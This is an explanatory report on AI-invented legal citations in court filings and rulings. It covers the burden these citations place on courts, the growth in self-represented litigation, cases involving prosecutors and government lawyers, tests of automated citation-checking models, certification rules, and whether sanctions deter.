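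Courts are even more vulnerable to false authorities when nobody opposes an application. Mullen pointed out that in a block transfer there is no other party to spot an error, and these applications are quick only because the judge can rely on the solicitors. If judges had to verify every rule a solicitor quoted, practitioners who had never used AI would wait longer for routine orders.

### More cases from people without lawyers

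AI has probably also added to courts' work by making it easier to sue without a lawyer, a effect largely separate from that of false authorities. The best evidence comes from the US federal courts, where the number of self-represented cases was stable for almost two decades before it rose sharply. The figures below are from Shah and Levy. The rows on docket entries count the documents and events that a court records in the first 180 days of a case.

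| Federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' | Before generative AI | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New self-represented cases per year | 23,210 | 41,490 |
| Self-represented share of new cases | about 11% | 16.8% |
| Docket entries per self-represented case | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| Docket entries per case with lawyers | 18.2 | 22.5 |

Self-represented filings have continued to grow. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 29,323 new self-represented cases for 2026 as of May. If that figure covers the first eight months of the federal fiscal year, October through May, the annual pace is about 44,000.

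Self-represented cases produced 158 percent more docket entries per court by the second quarter of 2025 than before generative AI. Entries per case rose by 38 percent, so the number of cases per court rose by about 87 percent (2.58 / 1.38 = 1.87) and contributed more to the increase. Entries per case also rose by 23 percent in cases with lawyers, which suggests that lawyers too are filing more now that drafting is easier.

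Neither Shah and Levy nor *The New Pro Se*, the University of Miami study, claims to prove that AI caused the increase. Everyone got access to the same chatbots at about the same time, so there is no group without AI to compare. But the pattern of growth is consistent with AI being a cause. The growth was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing a clear complaint is a large part of the work, and was almost absent in areas such as patents, where a case needs expert help throughout. In all but six states, people filed more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

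Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints, some of them by lawyers, through software that detects AI-generated text. It flagged 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. It flagged only one of 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, so false alarms can't explain the rise.

It is less certain whether filings have also become longer, because both studies mainly count cases, documents and citations, not pages. A contributor to Law & Inequality's *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs*, who worked at a firm that defends lawsuits in Minneapolis, noticed longer complaints and more motions, and found that they looked increasingly professional but were still legally unsound. This is one person's experience, from the side that has to answer such complaints.

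*The New Pro Se* provides some support for the point about unsound claims. In the civil rights and other statutory cases it examined, judges dismissed 61.1 percent of the complaints with signs of AI drafting and 53.6 percent of the others. The first group also had about 37 percent more citations per thousand words, which gave judges more to check. Those cases were more likely to end before the defendant answered, which limits the work they cause. But courts try to read self-represented people's papers generously, and looking for a valid claim behind poor drafting takes time even when the claim fails.

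This burden would exist even if every citation were real. In 2025, people without lawyers filed 18,280 more federal cases than in an average year before generative AI. They also accounted for about 309 of that year's US entries in Charlotin's database (59 percent), some of which came from state courts. That is roughly one reported false-authority matter for every 59 additional federal cases. Even if courts had reported only one in ten such matters, there would still have been almost six additional cases for each matter. Shah and Levy did not measure how many of the new cases contain false citations, but list this as future work.

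The two burdens also call for different responses. Time a judge spends looking for an invented case is wasted, but time spent on a new lawsuit may give someone a hearing they could not have had before. Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes Zhong, a software engineering manager who speaks English as a second language and has no legal training. He and his son used AI to draft and file their complaints in early 2025. Zhong calls the technology "a game changer" and has had some early success in court.

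## What it does to trust in lawyers, prosecutors and judgments

Lost trust is harder to measure than legal fees or a delayed trial. Judges rely on lawyers to cite real law, and the people in a case, especially those who lose, need to believe that the ruling rests on it. Courts also depend on the public to accept what judges decide, though most people never read a judgment. There is good evidence that false authorities damage judges' trust in particular lawyers, some evidence about the trust of people in a case, and almost none about the public's.

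### Judges and the lawyers in front of them

An English judge quoted in the High Court's *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) said that courts can do their work only if they can trust "without question" that lawyers are honest and make only arguments they can properly support. A false citation damages trust in the lawyer responsible and can also raise doubts about colleagues and clients. In *Cork v Smith*, the doubt extended to a client's witness statement.

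Distrust spread from one lawyer to his whole office in *Fivehouse*, the North Carolina case. Derence Fivehouse, who was representing himself in a challenge to a limit on weight-loss drugs under a US military health plan, caught false quotations in a government brief. Rudy Renfer, who signed the brief, had worked for the local U.S. Attorney's Office for 17 years. When Fivehouse objected, Renfer told the court that he had included incorrect citations inadvertently, and did not mention AI. Magistrate Judge Robert Numbers ordered the office's senior leaders to explain why he should not hold the whole office jointly responsible, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Prosecutor Used Fabricated Quotes in Court Filing*.

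Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Lawyer Quits Before Judicial Scolding for AI Brief Error* reports that Judge Numbers repeatedly suggested at the hearing that Renfer's explanations "strained credulity". W. Ellis Boyle, who led the office, had suspected that Renfer used AI but said he first heard it confirmed that day. Numbers publicly reprimanded Renfer in April 2026, after the office had fired him. He found that Renfer had knowingly submitted a brief with fabricated quotations, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge limits sanction for DOJ attorney fired over AI errors*. He also wrote that Renfer had disgraced "the entire office he formerly served", according to Law360's *Judge Publicly Scolds 'Disgraced' Ex-Prosecutor For AI Errors* (2026).

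This seems hard on colleagues who had nothing to do with the brief, but a judge who regularly reads an office's work can't easily tell which of its lawyers check their citations. Renfer's explanation probably did at least as much damage as the quotations. A judge who distrusts a lawyer's research can look up the cases, but can't look up much of what lawyers tell a court, such as why they missed a deadline or what a witness is likely to say.

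### Why errors by the state weigh more

Judge Numbers considered the errors "particularly odious" because Renfer worked for the government, according to Mealey's *Judge Reprimands Former U.S. Attorney For ‘Particularly Odious’ AI Conduct* (2026). Government lawyers appear in the same courts year after year, and American judges generally presume that officials have done their work properly. A prosecutor is also supposed to seek a just result, not merely a win. The person on the other side may be in custody or have no lawyer, which makes it hard to check the government's citations.

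Government lawyers accounted for very few of the cases in Pfefferkorn's count. But more is at stake when the state uses a false authority to keep someone in prison, as in *Payne*, where the court relied partly on a prosecutor's draft when it denied a new trial to a woman serving a life sentence.

A Justice Department brief in Michigan could have had a similar effect. An immigration judge had granted Izzeddin Daghra release on a $35,000 bond, but the government put the bond on hold and immigration authorities kept him in detention. In May 2026 he asked a federal court to review his detention. The government argued that the court had no power to second-guess bond decisions, and quoted a 2018 Sixth Circuit ruling, *Taylor v. Hott*, 724 F. App'x 387.

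Judge Hala Jarbou could not find the cited case, *Taylor*. Law&Crime's *'Nonexistent case law'* quotes her July order, in which she explained that the cited page, 387, belongs to a decision about commercial arbitration and that no federal case seemed to contain the quoted words. She concluded that AI had probably produced the citation. The Sixth Circuit hears appeals from Michigan's federal courts, but *Taylor* was cited to the Federal Appendix, which prints the circuit's unpublished rulings, so it would have been persuasive and not binding. If Jarbou had accepted it, she might have dismissed Daghra's petition without asking whether his detention was lawful.

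Instead, Jarbou asked the government in June to explain why it was still holding Daghra, and later that month noted that it had given no legal basis. The hold on the bond then expired. The government told the court that Daghra could leave once he paid, and Jarbou dismissed the petition because he had already received what he asked for. There is no sign that the false case prolonged his detention. Jarbou imposed no sanction, but warned the government not to cite nonexistent cases in future filings.

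### *R (LYC) v DPP*

Prosecutors also make decisions that no judge reviews unless someone brings a challenge. In England, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decides whether to charge suspects in serious cases and whether to continue a prosecution. One such decision concerned LYC, a boy whose identity is protected by a court order. Police arrested him in April 2024 over a serious sexual offense he allegedly committed at age 11.

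The CPS decided in October 2025 to charge LYC, and his solicitors asked it to reconsider the following February. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) describes what happened next, based on the High Court's judgment. On April 21, 2026, a senior prosecutor, Ravinder Dhillon, decided to continue. Dhillon's record of the decision referred three times to *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529, supposedly a Court of Appeal case. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. LYC's lawyers did not receive the record until October 7, less than two weeks before the hearing of his challenge, and then discovered that *R v J* does not exist.

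According to the judgment, the citation of *R v J* was in Dhillon's record, written months before the hearing to explain the decision that LYC was challenging. The headline of Rose's *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (2026) could give the impression that the CPS had cited the case in its legal argument.

On October 15 Dhillon said that the citation was an error and that she had meant *R v JTB*, a House of Lords decision from 2009. LYC's barrister responded that the principles in the record were not in that case either, were wrong in law and contradicted the CPS's own guidance. Lord Justice Holgate and Mr Justice Wall found Dhillon's explanation "unsatisfactory", but their "firm answer" was that this did not affect the challenge.

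The judges reached that answer by asking whether the principles were correct, whatever their source. LYC's barrister had accepted that this was the right question and that several of the principles were uncontroversial. The judges rejected her criticisms of the others and dismissed the challenge on October 29. The CPS had therefore cited a false source for principles that the judges did not consider wrong.

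The judges did not mention AI. Bot Mutiny relays a Guardian report that the case is understood to have come from an AI summary in internet search results. The CPS told the newspaper that the error arose from online legal research and that it had carried out an internal review. It also said its policy forbids using AI to make legal decisions and requires people to check AI output for accuracy.

The ruling is hard to fault legally. A court reviewing a decision to prosecute considers whether it was lawful, and if the court had sent this one back, the CPS would probably have made the same decision without the invented case. But LYC and his family have reason to be dissatisfied. A suspect cannot appeal against a decision to prosecute, and LYC did not see the reasons for this one until more than five months after the CPS had confirmed it. Two prosecutors had approved the decision, yet LYC's own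 lawyers had to find out that the case was invented. Rose notes that the court did not explain how the citation got into the record or indicate that it would take any action.

In the Guardian, Brian Flanagan, a law professor at Maynooth University, called the citation "a serious failure" because prosecutors had used it to argue for prosecuting a child, and said that "the power of the state is immense". His criticism is compatible with the ruling, because the judges were deciding whether the prosecution could lawfully continue, and a prosecutor's serious research failure does not necessarily make a prosecution unlawful.

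LYC's case was also the second within a year in which the CPS is known to have cited invented cases. According to Legal Futures, after the extradition appeals the CPS reminded its Extradition Unit lawyers that they must ensure their submissions are accurate, and shared the lessons more widely. Dhillon wrote her record seven weeks after the CPS had told the High Court that the earlier citations had probably come from AI. It is unclear whether the lessons had reached her by then. Two errors are too few to show how often prosecutors cite invented cases, but the second makes it harder to treat the first as one lawyer's lapse.

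### What a losing party can conclude

Everyone who relied on *R v J* must have done so without reading it, because the case does not exist. An ordinary legal mistake does not prove that the judge skipped the reading, since a judge can read a real case carefully and still misunderstand it. A losing party who discovers an invented case in a ruling therefore has good reason to wonder what else the judge did not read.

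The mother in *H. C. v. Contreras* had more reason for distrust than most, because the judge relied on the invented case after her lawyer had exposed it. She could reasonably have concluded that the judge had ignored her arguments. She had to appeal to get an answer to an objection she had already made, although the appeal did correct the ruling.

Some appeals courts have done more than correct the law. The Fifth Circuit gave the Mississippi schools case to a different judge, and in *Payne* the Georgia Supreme Court barred both sides' lawyers from writing the new order. A new judge or author gives the parties some assurance that someone will consider the case afresh, which correcting a citation in the old order would not.

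Fivehouse had similar doubts about a brief. According to FindLaw, he considered the origin of its false quotations "a material issue" because the court needed to know whether they came from the lawyer who signed the brief, an internal database or some undisclosed helper. The answer affects how far distrust should extend, because a faulty internal database might have supplied them to other government briefs too.

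### Doubting real judgments

The last harm Castel listed in *Mata* was that a litigant might defy a real ruling by pretending to doubt its authenticity. Writers on faked video call a similar problem the liar's dividend. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a real recording can dismiss it as fake. There seems to be no reported case of a litigant seriously attempting this with a court ruling.

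One reason is that court orders are easy to authenticate. The people bound by an order usually receive it from the court or from a lawyer in the case, and the clerk has the original, so a phone call can disprove a claim that the order is fake. It is easier to claim that a precedent from another court is fake, since the litigant has no direct connection to the case, but the other side can produce a copy from the court or a publisher.

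This protection weakens when a court replaces its own orders. Judge Wingate's corrected order in the Mississippi case, for example, has the same date as the faulty one it replaced. Anyone who had kept the original would have a genuine court order that did not match the one on the docket. A lawyer who compared the two without knowing the history might well suspect a forgery. The court could have avoided this by marking the original as withdrawn and leaving it on the docket.

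The Indian Supreme Court's zero-tolerance rule gives losing parties a different reason to raise doubts. Sometimes the doubt is justified, as it was in the Quanta Logistics case. But a party could also challenge an obscure real case in the hope that nobody will find it in time.

Honest mistakes about real cases are probably a bigger problem than deliberate ones. As Liu and colleagues found, a search of a free collection can fail for a genuine case. How much a failed search proves depends on how complete the database is and how common invented cases are. If a share *f* of citations is invented, and the database lacks a share *m* of the real ones, the chance that a missing case is invented is

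*f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*) × *m*).

Suppose 10 of 1,000 citations are invented and a free database lacks 5 percent of the real cases. Searches will fail for the 10 invented cases and about 50 real ones, so only one in six failed searches will involve an invented case. If a paid database lacks only 0.5 percent of the real cases, searches will fail for about five real ones, and two thirds of the failed searches will involve an invented case. These hypothetical figures show why a failed search in a free database is a reason to check further but not enough to accuse anyone.

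Self-represented litigants are at a disadvantage whether they make such an accusation or face one. They often have access only to free databases, so they are more likely to mistake a real case for an invented one, and they may struggle to prove that a case they cited is real. No court appears to have penalized anyone for citing a case that later turned out to exist, although such a mistake could easily go unreported.

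Asking for a copy is a sensible way to check that a cited case exists, but the copy has to come from a source that the person who cited the case does not control, such as the issuing court or an established publisher. In *Mata*, ChatGPT had written the copies as well as the citations.

### Whether exposure and correction help

Reports of false authorities do not necessarily reduce trust. A person who reads about *Fivehouse* learns that someone without a lawyer challenged the federal government and was right, and that a judge took the complaint seriously enough to summon the head of the government lawyer's office. The lawyer, Renfer, lost his job. Judge Numbers of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina wrote that further sanctions would ordinarily have been justified to protect the integrity of the process, but the court only reprimanded Renfer because of what he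 had already suffered.

The Justice Department's own ethics office later found, in what appears to be the same case, that a lawyer had used AI to draft a filing with invented quotations and had then misled the court. Its summary, released in November 2026, described the violations as committed "knowingly and intentionally". Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026) reports that the office referred its findings to a unit that can recommend action by state bars, which license lawyers.

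A correction is more convincing when it includes a check of the lawyer's other work. The Law Gazette reports that the CPS apologized for the false citations in the extradition appeals, and apologized again after giving the court wrong information about who had noticed them. Unlike the apologies, the CPS's review of the lawyer's other cases could show whether the lawyer had made the same mistake elsewhere. An outside review would have been more convincing, since the CPS had an interest in the result.

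Secrecy weakens this effect. The Justice Department published its findings without names, and the public can connect them to Renfer only because Bloomberg Law noticed that the details matched its earlier reporting. The Mississippi court refused to put Wingate's first order back on the record. Both institutions acknowledged a problem, but outsiders could not learn the full story from their accounts.

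How Fivehouse found the false quotations is less reassuring than what happened afterward. According to FindLaw, he had spent decades reading regulations and judicial opinions, which made the invented wording stand out to him. Many other people would have missed it. The discovery depended heavily on who the opponent was, so it would be too optimistic to conclude from this case that courts reliably catch false authorities.

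Some loss of trust is justified. If lawyers check their citations less carefully than people had assumed, people should trust those citations less until the checking improves. The loss is harmful when it spreads to careful lawyers and sound judgments, or when it leads people to ignore rulings they have no reason to doubt.

### Surveys of public confidence

The *Ayinde* judges warned of serious implications for public confidence if lawyers misuse AI, and Castel wrote that fake opinions promote cynicism about the legal profession and the courts. Both claims are plausible, but no survey or experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the effect of false citations on public confidence in courts. In separate studies of American courts, Thomson Reuters and Jaitley and colleagues questioned judges and court staff, so their results can show concern within the courts but not what the public thinks.

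An ordinary opinion poll would probably miss any effect on public trust. Suppose that one person in five hears about a false-authority case in a given year, and that the share of those people who trust the courts falls by five percentage points. Across the whole public, the share falls by only one point. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, and a controversial ruling or a political dispute could easily change confidence by more than one point in the same year.

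If about half of the public trusts the courts, the number of people needed in each of two polls to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of *d* is roughly

3.92 / *d*².

To detect a one-point change (*d* = 0.01), each poll would need about 39,000 people. Even then, the polls could not show what caused the change.

An experiment could do better by randomly assigning people to read one of four accounts. The first could describe a court case with no errors, the second a judge who misread a real precedent without using AI, and the third a judge who relied on a case invented by AI. The fourth could repeat the third and add a paragraph on how an appeals court exposed and corrected the error. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether an AI invention does more damage than an ordinary mistake, and comparing the third and fourth would show whether correction repairs any of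 that damage. Detecting differences of five points would require about 1,570 people per group, or roughly 6,300 in total. The researchers could also vary whether a private lawyer or a prosecutor supplied the invented case, to test whether the public, like Judge Numbers, holds the state to a higher standard.

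## Which checks stop false authorities, and how well they work

Checking a citation takes the least effort before it is filed, so courts give filers the main duty to check. Certificates, software, court staff and penalties matter because many filers don't check.

### The duty to check before filing

The High Court set out the duty of lawyers in England on June 6, 2025, when Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson dealt with two cases together. Lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before they advise a client or address a court. The sources the judges listed include two free ones, the government's legislation database and the National Archives' collection of judgments. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on research that someone else did with AI.

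In the first case, Frederick Ayinde wanted Haringey council in London to house him while it reviewed its decision that he had no priority need. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, represented him, and Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, wrote the legal grounds. She cited five cases that do not exist. One of them, *El Gendi v Camden*, had the citation of a real judgment about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the law required the council to house people during a review, although the statute provides only that the council "may" do so.

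The council's solicitor told the law centre on February 4, 2025, that he could not find the five cases. A paralegal there asked Forey for copies that day and again over the next few weeks, but never got them. On March 5 the law centre sent the council an email, drafted by Forey, that referred to "cosmetic errors" and refused to explain them. Mr Justice Ritchie ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each in wasted costs. The law centre had not been checking its barristers' citations, and its chief executive has since told staff to check all of them.

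Forey denied using AI tools for her research, though she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realizing it. The High Court saw two possible explanations, that she had deliberately cited fake cases or that she had used AI and untruthfully denied it in a witness statement. Either would be contempt of court. The judges decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because they could not use such proceedings to examine how others had trained and supervised her. They referred her and the law centre's chief executive to their regulators.

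In the second case, Hamad Al-Haroun was suing Qatar National Bank and another company for £89.4 million. He and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, gave the court 45 citations. Eighteen of the cases did not exist, including one attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge handling the case. Many of the others were irrelevant or did not contain the words quoted from them. Al-Haroun had done the research himself, partly with AI, and Hussain had relied on it without checking. The High Court accepted that Hussain had not known the citations were false, since a deliberate deception of this kind would have been bound to fail, but it referred him to his regulator.

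Penalties range from public criticism, costs orders and striking out a case to referral to a regulator, contempt proceedings and referral to the police. The judges said that public criticism alone would rarely be enough. Contempt carries up to two years in prison, but the person must have known that the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true, so carelessness is not enough. Deliberately using false material to interfere with justice can amount to perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life. Years before these tools existed, a barrister went to prison for 12 months for causing someone else to put a fake authority before a court.

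English regulators had been publishing warnings since 2023, and the judges concluded that guidance on its own was "insufficient". Later events support that conclusion. The prosecution's barrister in the Romanian extradition appeals repeated two invented cases six days after their judgment, and Pinsent Masons sent a court an invented insolvency rule the following March.

Policies at large American firms have also failed to stop false citations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) describes two motions with five false citations, filed by the firm Butler Snow on behalf of a former state prisons chief. The firm had warned its lawyers about AI in June 2023. They needed written permission to use it for research and had to check the results by traditional methods. Matthew Reeves, a partner who knew about the policy, added citations from ChatGPT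 without checking them. William Cranford, who drafted and filed the motions, proofread the additions but did not normally check citations that his supervisors had inserted. William Lunsford, who led the group, assumed that someone else would check them. All three lawyers' names appeared on both motions. Opposing lawyers, representing a prisoner, exposed the false citations.

Experiments suggest that general warnings have limited effects. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a Boston University study in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT summarizes academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex math. The warning about summaries led students to check them more often, but the warning about math made no significant difference. Some students said they trusted AI with math, and some blamed the time limit. In a Wharton business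 school experiment, feedback on each answer and cash for correct ones made people less likely to accept faulty AI answers, but they still accepted some. Neither study tested lawyers, but lawyers also face deadlines and sometimes trust AI when they shouldn't.

### Certificates and copies at filing

A court can require filers to promise that the authorities they cite are real. Several local courts in Florida had made filers disclose AI use and certify accuracy, each in its own way, until the Supreme Court of Florida (2026) replaced their requirements with one rule in *In re Representations by Signers of Filings*. Under the rule, which took effect on June 15, 2026, anyone who signs a filing, lawyer or not, represents that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". After giving the signer a chance to respond, a judge can impose penalties including a reprimand, legal fees, dismissal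 and contempt. Local courts may no longer impose their own disclosure or certification requirements.

The rule applies whether or not the signer used AI, so a judge does not need to decide whether a denial like Forey's is true. The new clause about authorities is also strict. Signers vouch for a document's general grounds only to the best of their knowledge, but the clause has no such qualification. It may not cover invented holdings, because a lawyer could argue that a citation with the right name, volume and page is accurate even if the case does not support the point. The older requirement of good grounds might cover that error instead.

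A certification rule will prevent false citations only if signing makes people look up their cases. Lawyers in federal courts already vouch for their legal claims under Rule 11. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. It received 13 comments, many arguing that existing rules were enough, and decided to post a reminder instead. Elrod (2026) recounts this history in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, an opinion that penalizes a lawyer for false quotations. A certificate might not have stopped the lawyer, since she later gave the judges evasive answers to direct questions.

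No published study seems to compare filings before and after Florida's change in June 2026. Such a study could be a good test of certificates because local courts had different requirements before the change. If certificates work, false citations should have fallen most in the courts that had not previously required certificates.

A certificate could be more useful to people without lawyers if the form explained that a chatbot can invent a case, because many do not know this. Liu and colleagues give the example of New Jersey's December 2024 guide for self-represented litigants, which did not mention AI.

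A stronger rule than Florida's would require a copy of each authority or a link to it. Copies helped in an early case described in the High Court's judgment, a British tax appeal from 2023. Mrs Harber, who represented herself, relied on nine invented tribunal decisions that she said a friend in a solicitor's office had supplied. She asked how the tribunal could know that the tax authority's cases were any more genuine than hers. The tribunal pointed out that the tax authority had provided full copies of the judgments, which were also on public websites.

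Forey could not have met such a requirement for her five cases. But a copy proves little if the filer could have made it, as the ChatGPT excerpts in *Mata* showed. A link to the court's own website is safer and makes it easier to check a quotation or holding, although someone still has to read the judgment.

How hard it is to provide links depends on the country. In Canada, the nonprofit CanLII offers free access to judgments from every jurisdiction, and Liu and colleagues cite a tribunal that described checking a case as "a simple search on CanLII". In the United States, the official federal records system charges by the page, and commercial services can charge up to $100 per query. A strict rule requiring links there could keep out people whose cases are genuine but who cannot afford copies.

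### Automated checking on receipt

A judicial assistant, one of the court's own researchers, checked the 45 citations in *Al-Haroun*. Software could do some of this work for every filing. The simplest software extracts each citation and looks for it in a database. More advanced software also compares the cited judgment with the brief.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson at Princeton tested the second kind. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers were likely to be using generative AI, and put errors into half of them. They replaced citations with nonexistent ones, swapped case names, altered page numbers, changed a word or two in quotations, and rewrote holdings to change their meaning. They also added 300 AI-written statements of what real cases had decided, most of them wrong. The full collection has 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them with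 errors. The researchers kept 390 of the 1,300 excerpts and statements for the test.

Their system lets a model take up to 30 steps per excerpt, such as looking up a citation in the free CourtListener database or searching a judgment's text or the web. The model keeps a running list of what it has confirmed, rejected or not yet settled. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used its own working method and similar search tools.

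| Percent | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citations found | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Mismatched names found | 100 | 84 | 100 |
| Altered quotations found | 95 | 72 | 79 |
| Altered holdings found | 83 | 66 | 60 |
| Wrong page numbers found | 53 | 4 | 19 |
| All errors found | 84 | 63 | 67 |
| Flags that were correct | 41 | 76 | 17 |

GPT-5 found the most errors, but more than half of its flags were wrong. Claude Code missed more errors but raised far fewer false alarms. Search tools helped a great deal. Without them, GPT-5 found only 58 percent of the errors. Page numbers were the hardest to check because free copies of judgments often lack the page numbers of the printed reports.

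Some failures had little to do with legal understanding. In 37 percent of the missed errors that the researchers examined, GPT-5 had run out of steps, sometimes after repeating the same failed search. Another 31 percent came from problems such as stopping early or giving the answer in the wrong format. False alarms often came from gaps in CourtListener. Of 132 genuine citations that a lookup there could not find, Gemini flagged 87 as false, GPT-5 33 and Claude Code 14.

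False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary filings, where a much smaller share of citations is false. About a quarter of the citations in the Princeton collection contained errors. If each flag concerned a different citation, the results imply about 40 false alarms per 100 sound citations for GPT-5 and about six for Claude Code. Suppose a court checks 1,000 citations, of which 20 are false. At those rates, GPT-5 would find 17 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 390 others, so only one flag in 24 would be right. Claude Code would find about 13 and wrongly flag about 63, so one flag in six would be right. These estimates are rough because one citation can attract several flags, but they show why a flag should lead to a human check and not directly to an accusation.

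The test may be harder than real life because AI tools often invent whole quotations, which should be easier to detect than a single changed word. But its excerpts were easier to check than real briefs, which can have hundreds of citations, because each excerpt had fewer than 18. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models would probably do better.

### Why checking a holding is harder than finding a case

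A checker can confirm that a case exists by finding one matching record in a reliable database. To confirm a holding, the checker has to find the relevant passage, understand it, and decide whether it is the court's ruling, a side remark or a dissenting judge's view. A case that does not support the claim may contain no passage that contradicts it, so the checker has to read the whole judgment to be sure.

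In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz gave seven models the full text of recent decisions by New York's highest court, along with 3,396 short claims about them. The models had to label each claim as supported by, contradicted by or not found in the decision. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97 percent of the time. The researchers had also used that model to collect the real examples on which they based the claims, which may have helped it.

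Overall, the seven models accepted as supported 4 percent of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15 percent of the claims that were absent from it. The weakest model, Llama 3.3, accepted almost half of the absent claims. Models sometimes relied on general legal knowledge instead of the text. They also had some trouble with claims that attributed a majority's ruling to a dissenting judge, or the reverse.

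These models did not have to search for anything, unlike those in the Princeton test. The two tests used different claims, so their scores are not directly comparable, but they suggest better access to judgments would improve automated checking. Using several models could also help. On 290 of the New York claims, at least three of the seven models were wrong, but all seven were wrong on only eight.

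### Checks inside the judge's office

Before a judge issues a ruling, staff can recheck the authorities it cites, whatever their source. In Judge Wingate's chambers, the second reviewer can also check quotations and holdings against printed copies of the cited cases. Judge Neals added several levels of review and a written ban on drafting with AI. The reviews may matter more than the ban, because an intern had used AI despite an earlier spoken ban.

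Official guidance leaves much of this to individual judges. The Senate Judiciary Committee reports that the US federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance on July 31, 2025, which lets judges and staff use and experiment with AI and suggests that they consider whether to disclose that use. Wingate's and Neals's faulty rulings predate the guidance, so they do not show whether it works. English judges have had guidance since December 2023. It tells them to check anything an AI tool gives them and describes such tools as a poor way to find new information that judges cannot verify independently.

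Judges can also stop accepting draft orders from lawyers, as the Georgia Supreme Court required for the new order in *Payne*. This removes the easiest way for a party's false citation to get into a ruling. It does not stop a judge from copying a passage from a brief, as apparently happened in *H. C. v. Contreras*, or a clerk from using AI. It also takes up more of judges' time.

A court that has no time to check the briefs could still look up every authority in the much shorter draft order before signing it. The trial court's order in *Shahid* cited only two cases, both invented, so the check would have taken minutes.

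### Whether sanctions deter

Once a false authority has reached a court, a sanction can only punish the person responsible and discourage others. Earlier courts had mostly fined lawyers between $500 and $5,000. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Judge Anna Manasco decided that fines were not doing enough, reasoning that if fines and embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite".

Manasco publicly reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to the bodies that license them. They had to send her order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case, and to every lawyer at their firm. She did not penalize the firm, which had tried to prevent the problem and paid for an outside review of its lawyers' other filings. The results of that review also persuaded her not to suspend the three from practicing in her district.

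Manasco's argument about deterrence is weaker than it sounds, because a running total of cases can't fall even if lawyers become much more careful. EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* reports at least 144 known US cases around the time of her ruling, and UNC Law Library reported 1,058 by June 2026. If that rise showed that fines had failed, it would also show that her stricter sanctions had failed. The quarterly counts did fall later in 2026, but that does not prove that sanctions work, because better models could also have reduced the number of cases.

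The number of briefs with false authorities can rise even when sanctions deter lawyers. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 4 percent, or 400, contain false authorities. The next year they file 40,000, but fear of sanctions cuts the share to 2 percent. The number of bad briefs doubles to 800, instead of the 1,600 there would have been without sanctions. Better detection would make the recorded increase even larger. Recorded totals also include self-represented people, who account for about three fifths of US cases and may never have heard of a lawyer's punishment.

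Repeat offenders are better evidence that sanctions and warnings do not stop everyone. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court penalized a lawyer who had promised not to cite invented cases again. According to Scientific American, a justice noted that the lawyer then cited more "at the end of the very next sentence". But a few such lawyers do not show how many others became more careful after a penalty. In Pfefferkorn's study, five lawyers appeared in more than one of the 114 cases, which suggests that most did not quickly get caught again, though many had been penalized too recently to tell.

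*Fletcher v. Experian*, decided seven months after *Johnson*, shows that appeals courts still use modest fines. In an identity theft lawsuit, the trial judge penalized one of the plaintiff's lawyers for failing to investigate the claims before suing. His colleague Heather Hersh argued against that penalty on appeal in a brief that contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. She cited one case as reversing a similar penalty when it had upheld one. In December 2025, the Fifth Circuit ordered her to explain the brief. It canceled the first lawyer's penalty for other reasons in January 2026 and ruled on her conduct in February.

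Hersh first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. The judges searched the case summaries on the websites she named and could not find the quotations. They concluded that she had used AI to write much or all of the brief, had not checked it and had misled them about it. They ordered her to pay $2,500. Nine days earlier, the Tenth Circuit had fined another lawyer $1,000 for citing nonexistent cases and sent its order to disciplinary authorities, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026) reports. The Sixth Circuit was much harsher in *Whiting*, where two lawyers faced penalties and fees of more than $116,000. Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* describes more than 24 fake citations and other misconduct in that case.

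Manasco wanted sanctions to make unchecked AI research unprofitable. For a lawyer who weighs the risks, the expected penalty is

*q* × *d* × *F*,

where *q* is the chance that unchecked research contains a false authority, *d* is the chance that a court catches and punishes it, and *F* is the penalty. Suppose *q* is 20 percent and *d* is 50 percent. A $3,000 fine then has an expected cost of $300. If skipping the check saves two hours at $300 an hour, the fine would have to exceed $6,000 to make the shortcut unprofitable. If courts caught 90 percent of false authorities, about $3,300 would be enough. Better detection would also stop more false authorities from influencing a case, which a larger fine cannot do once someone has filed them.

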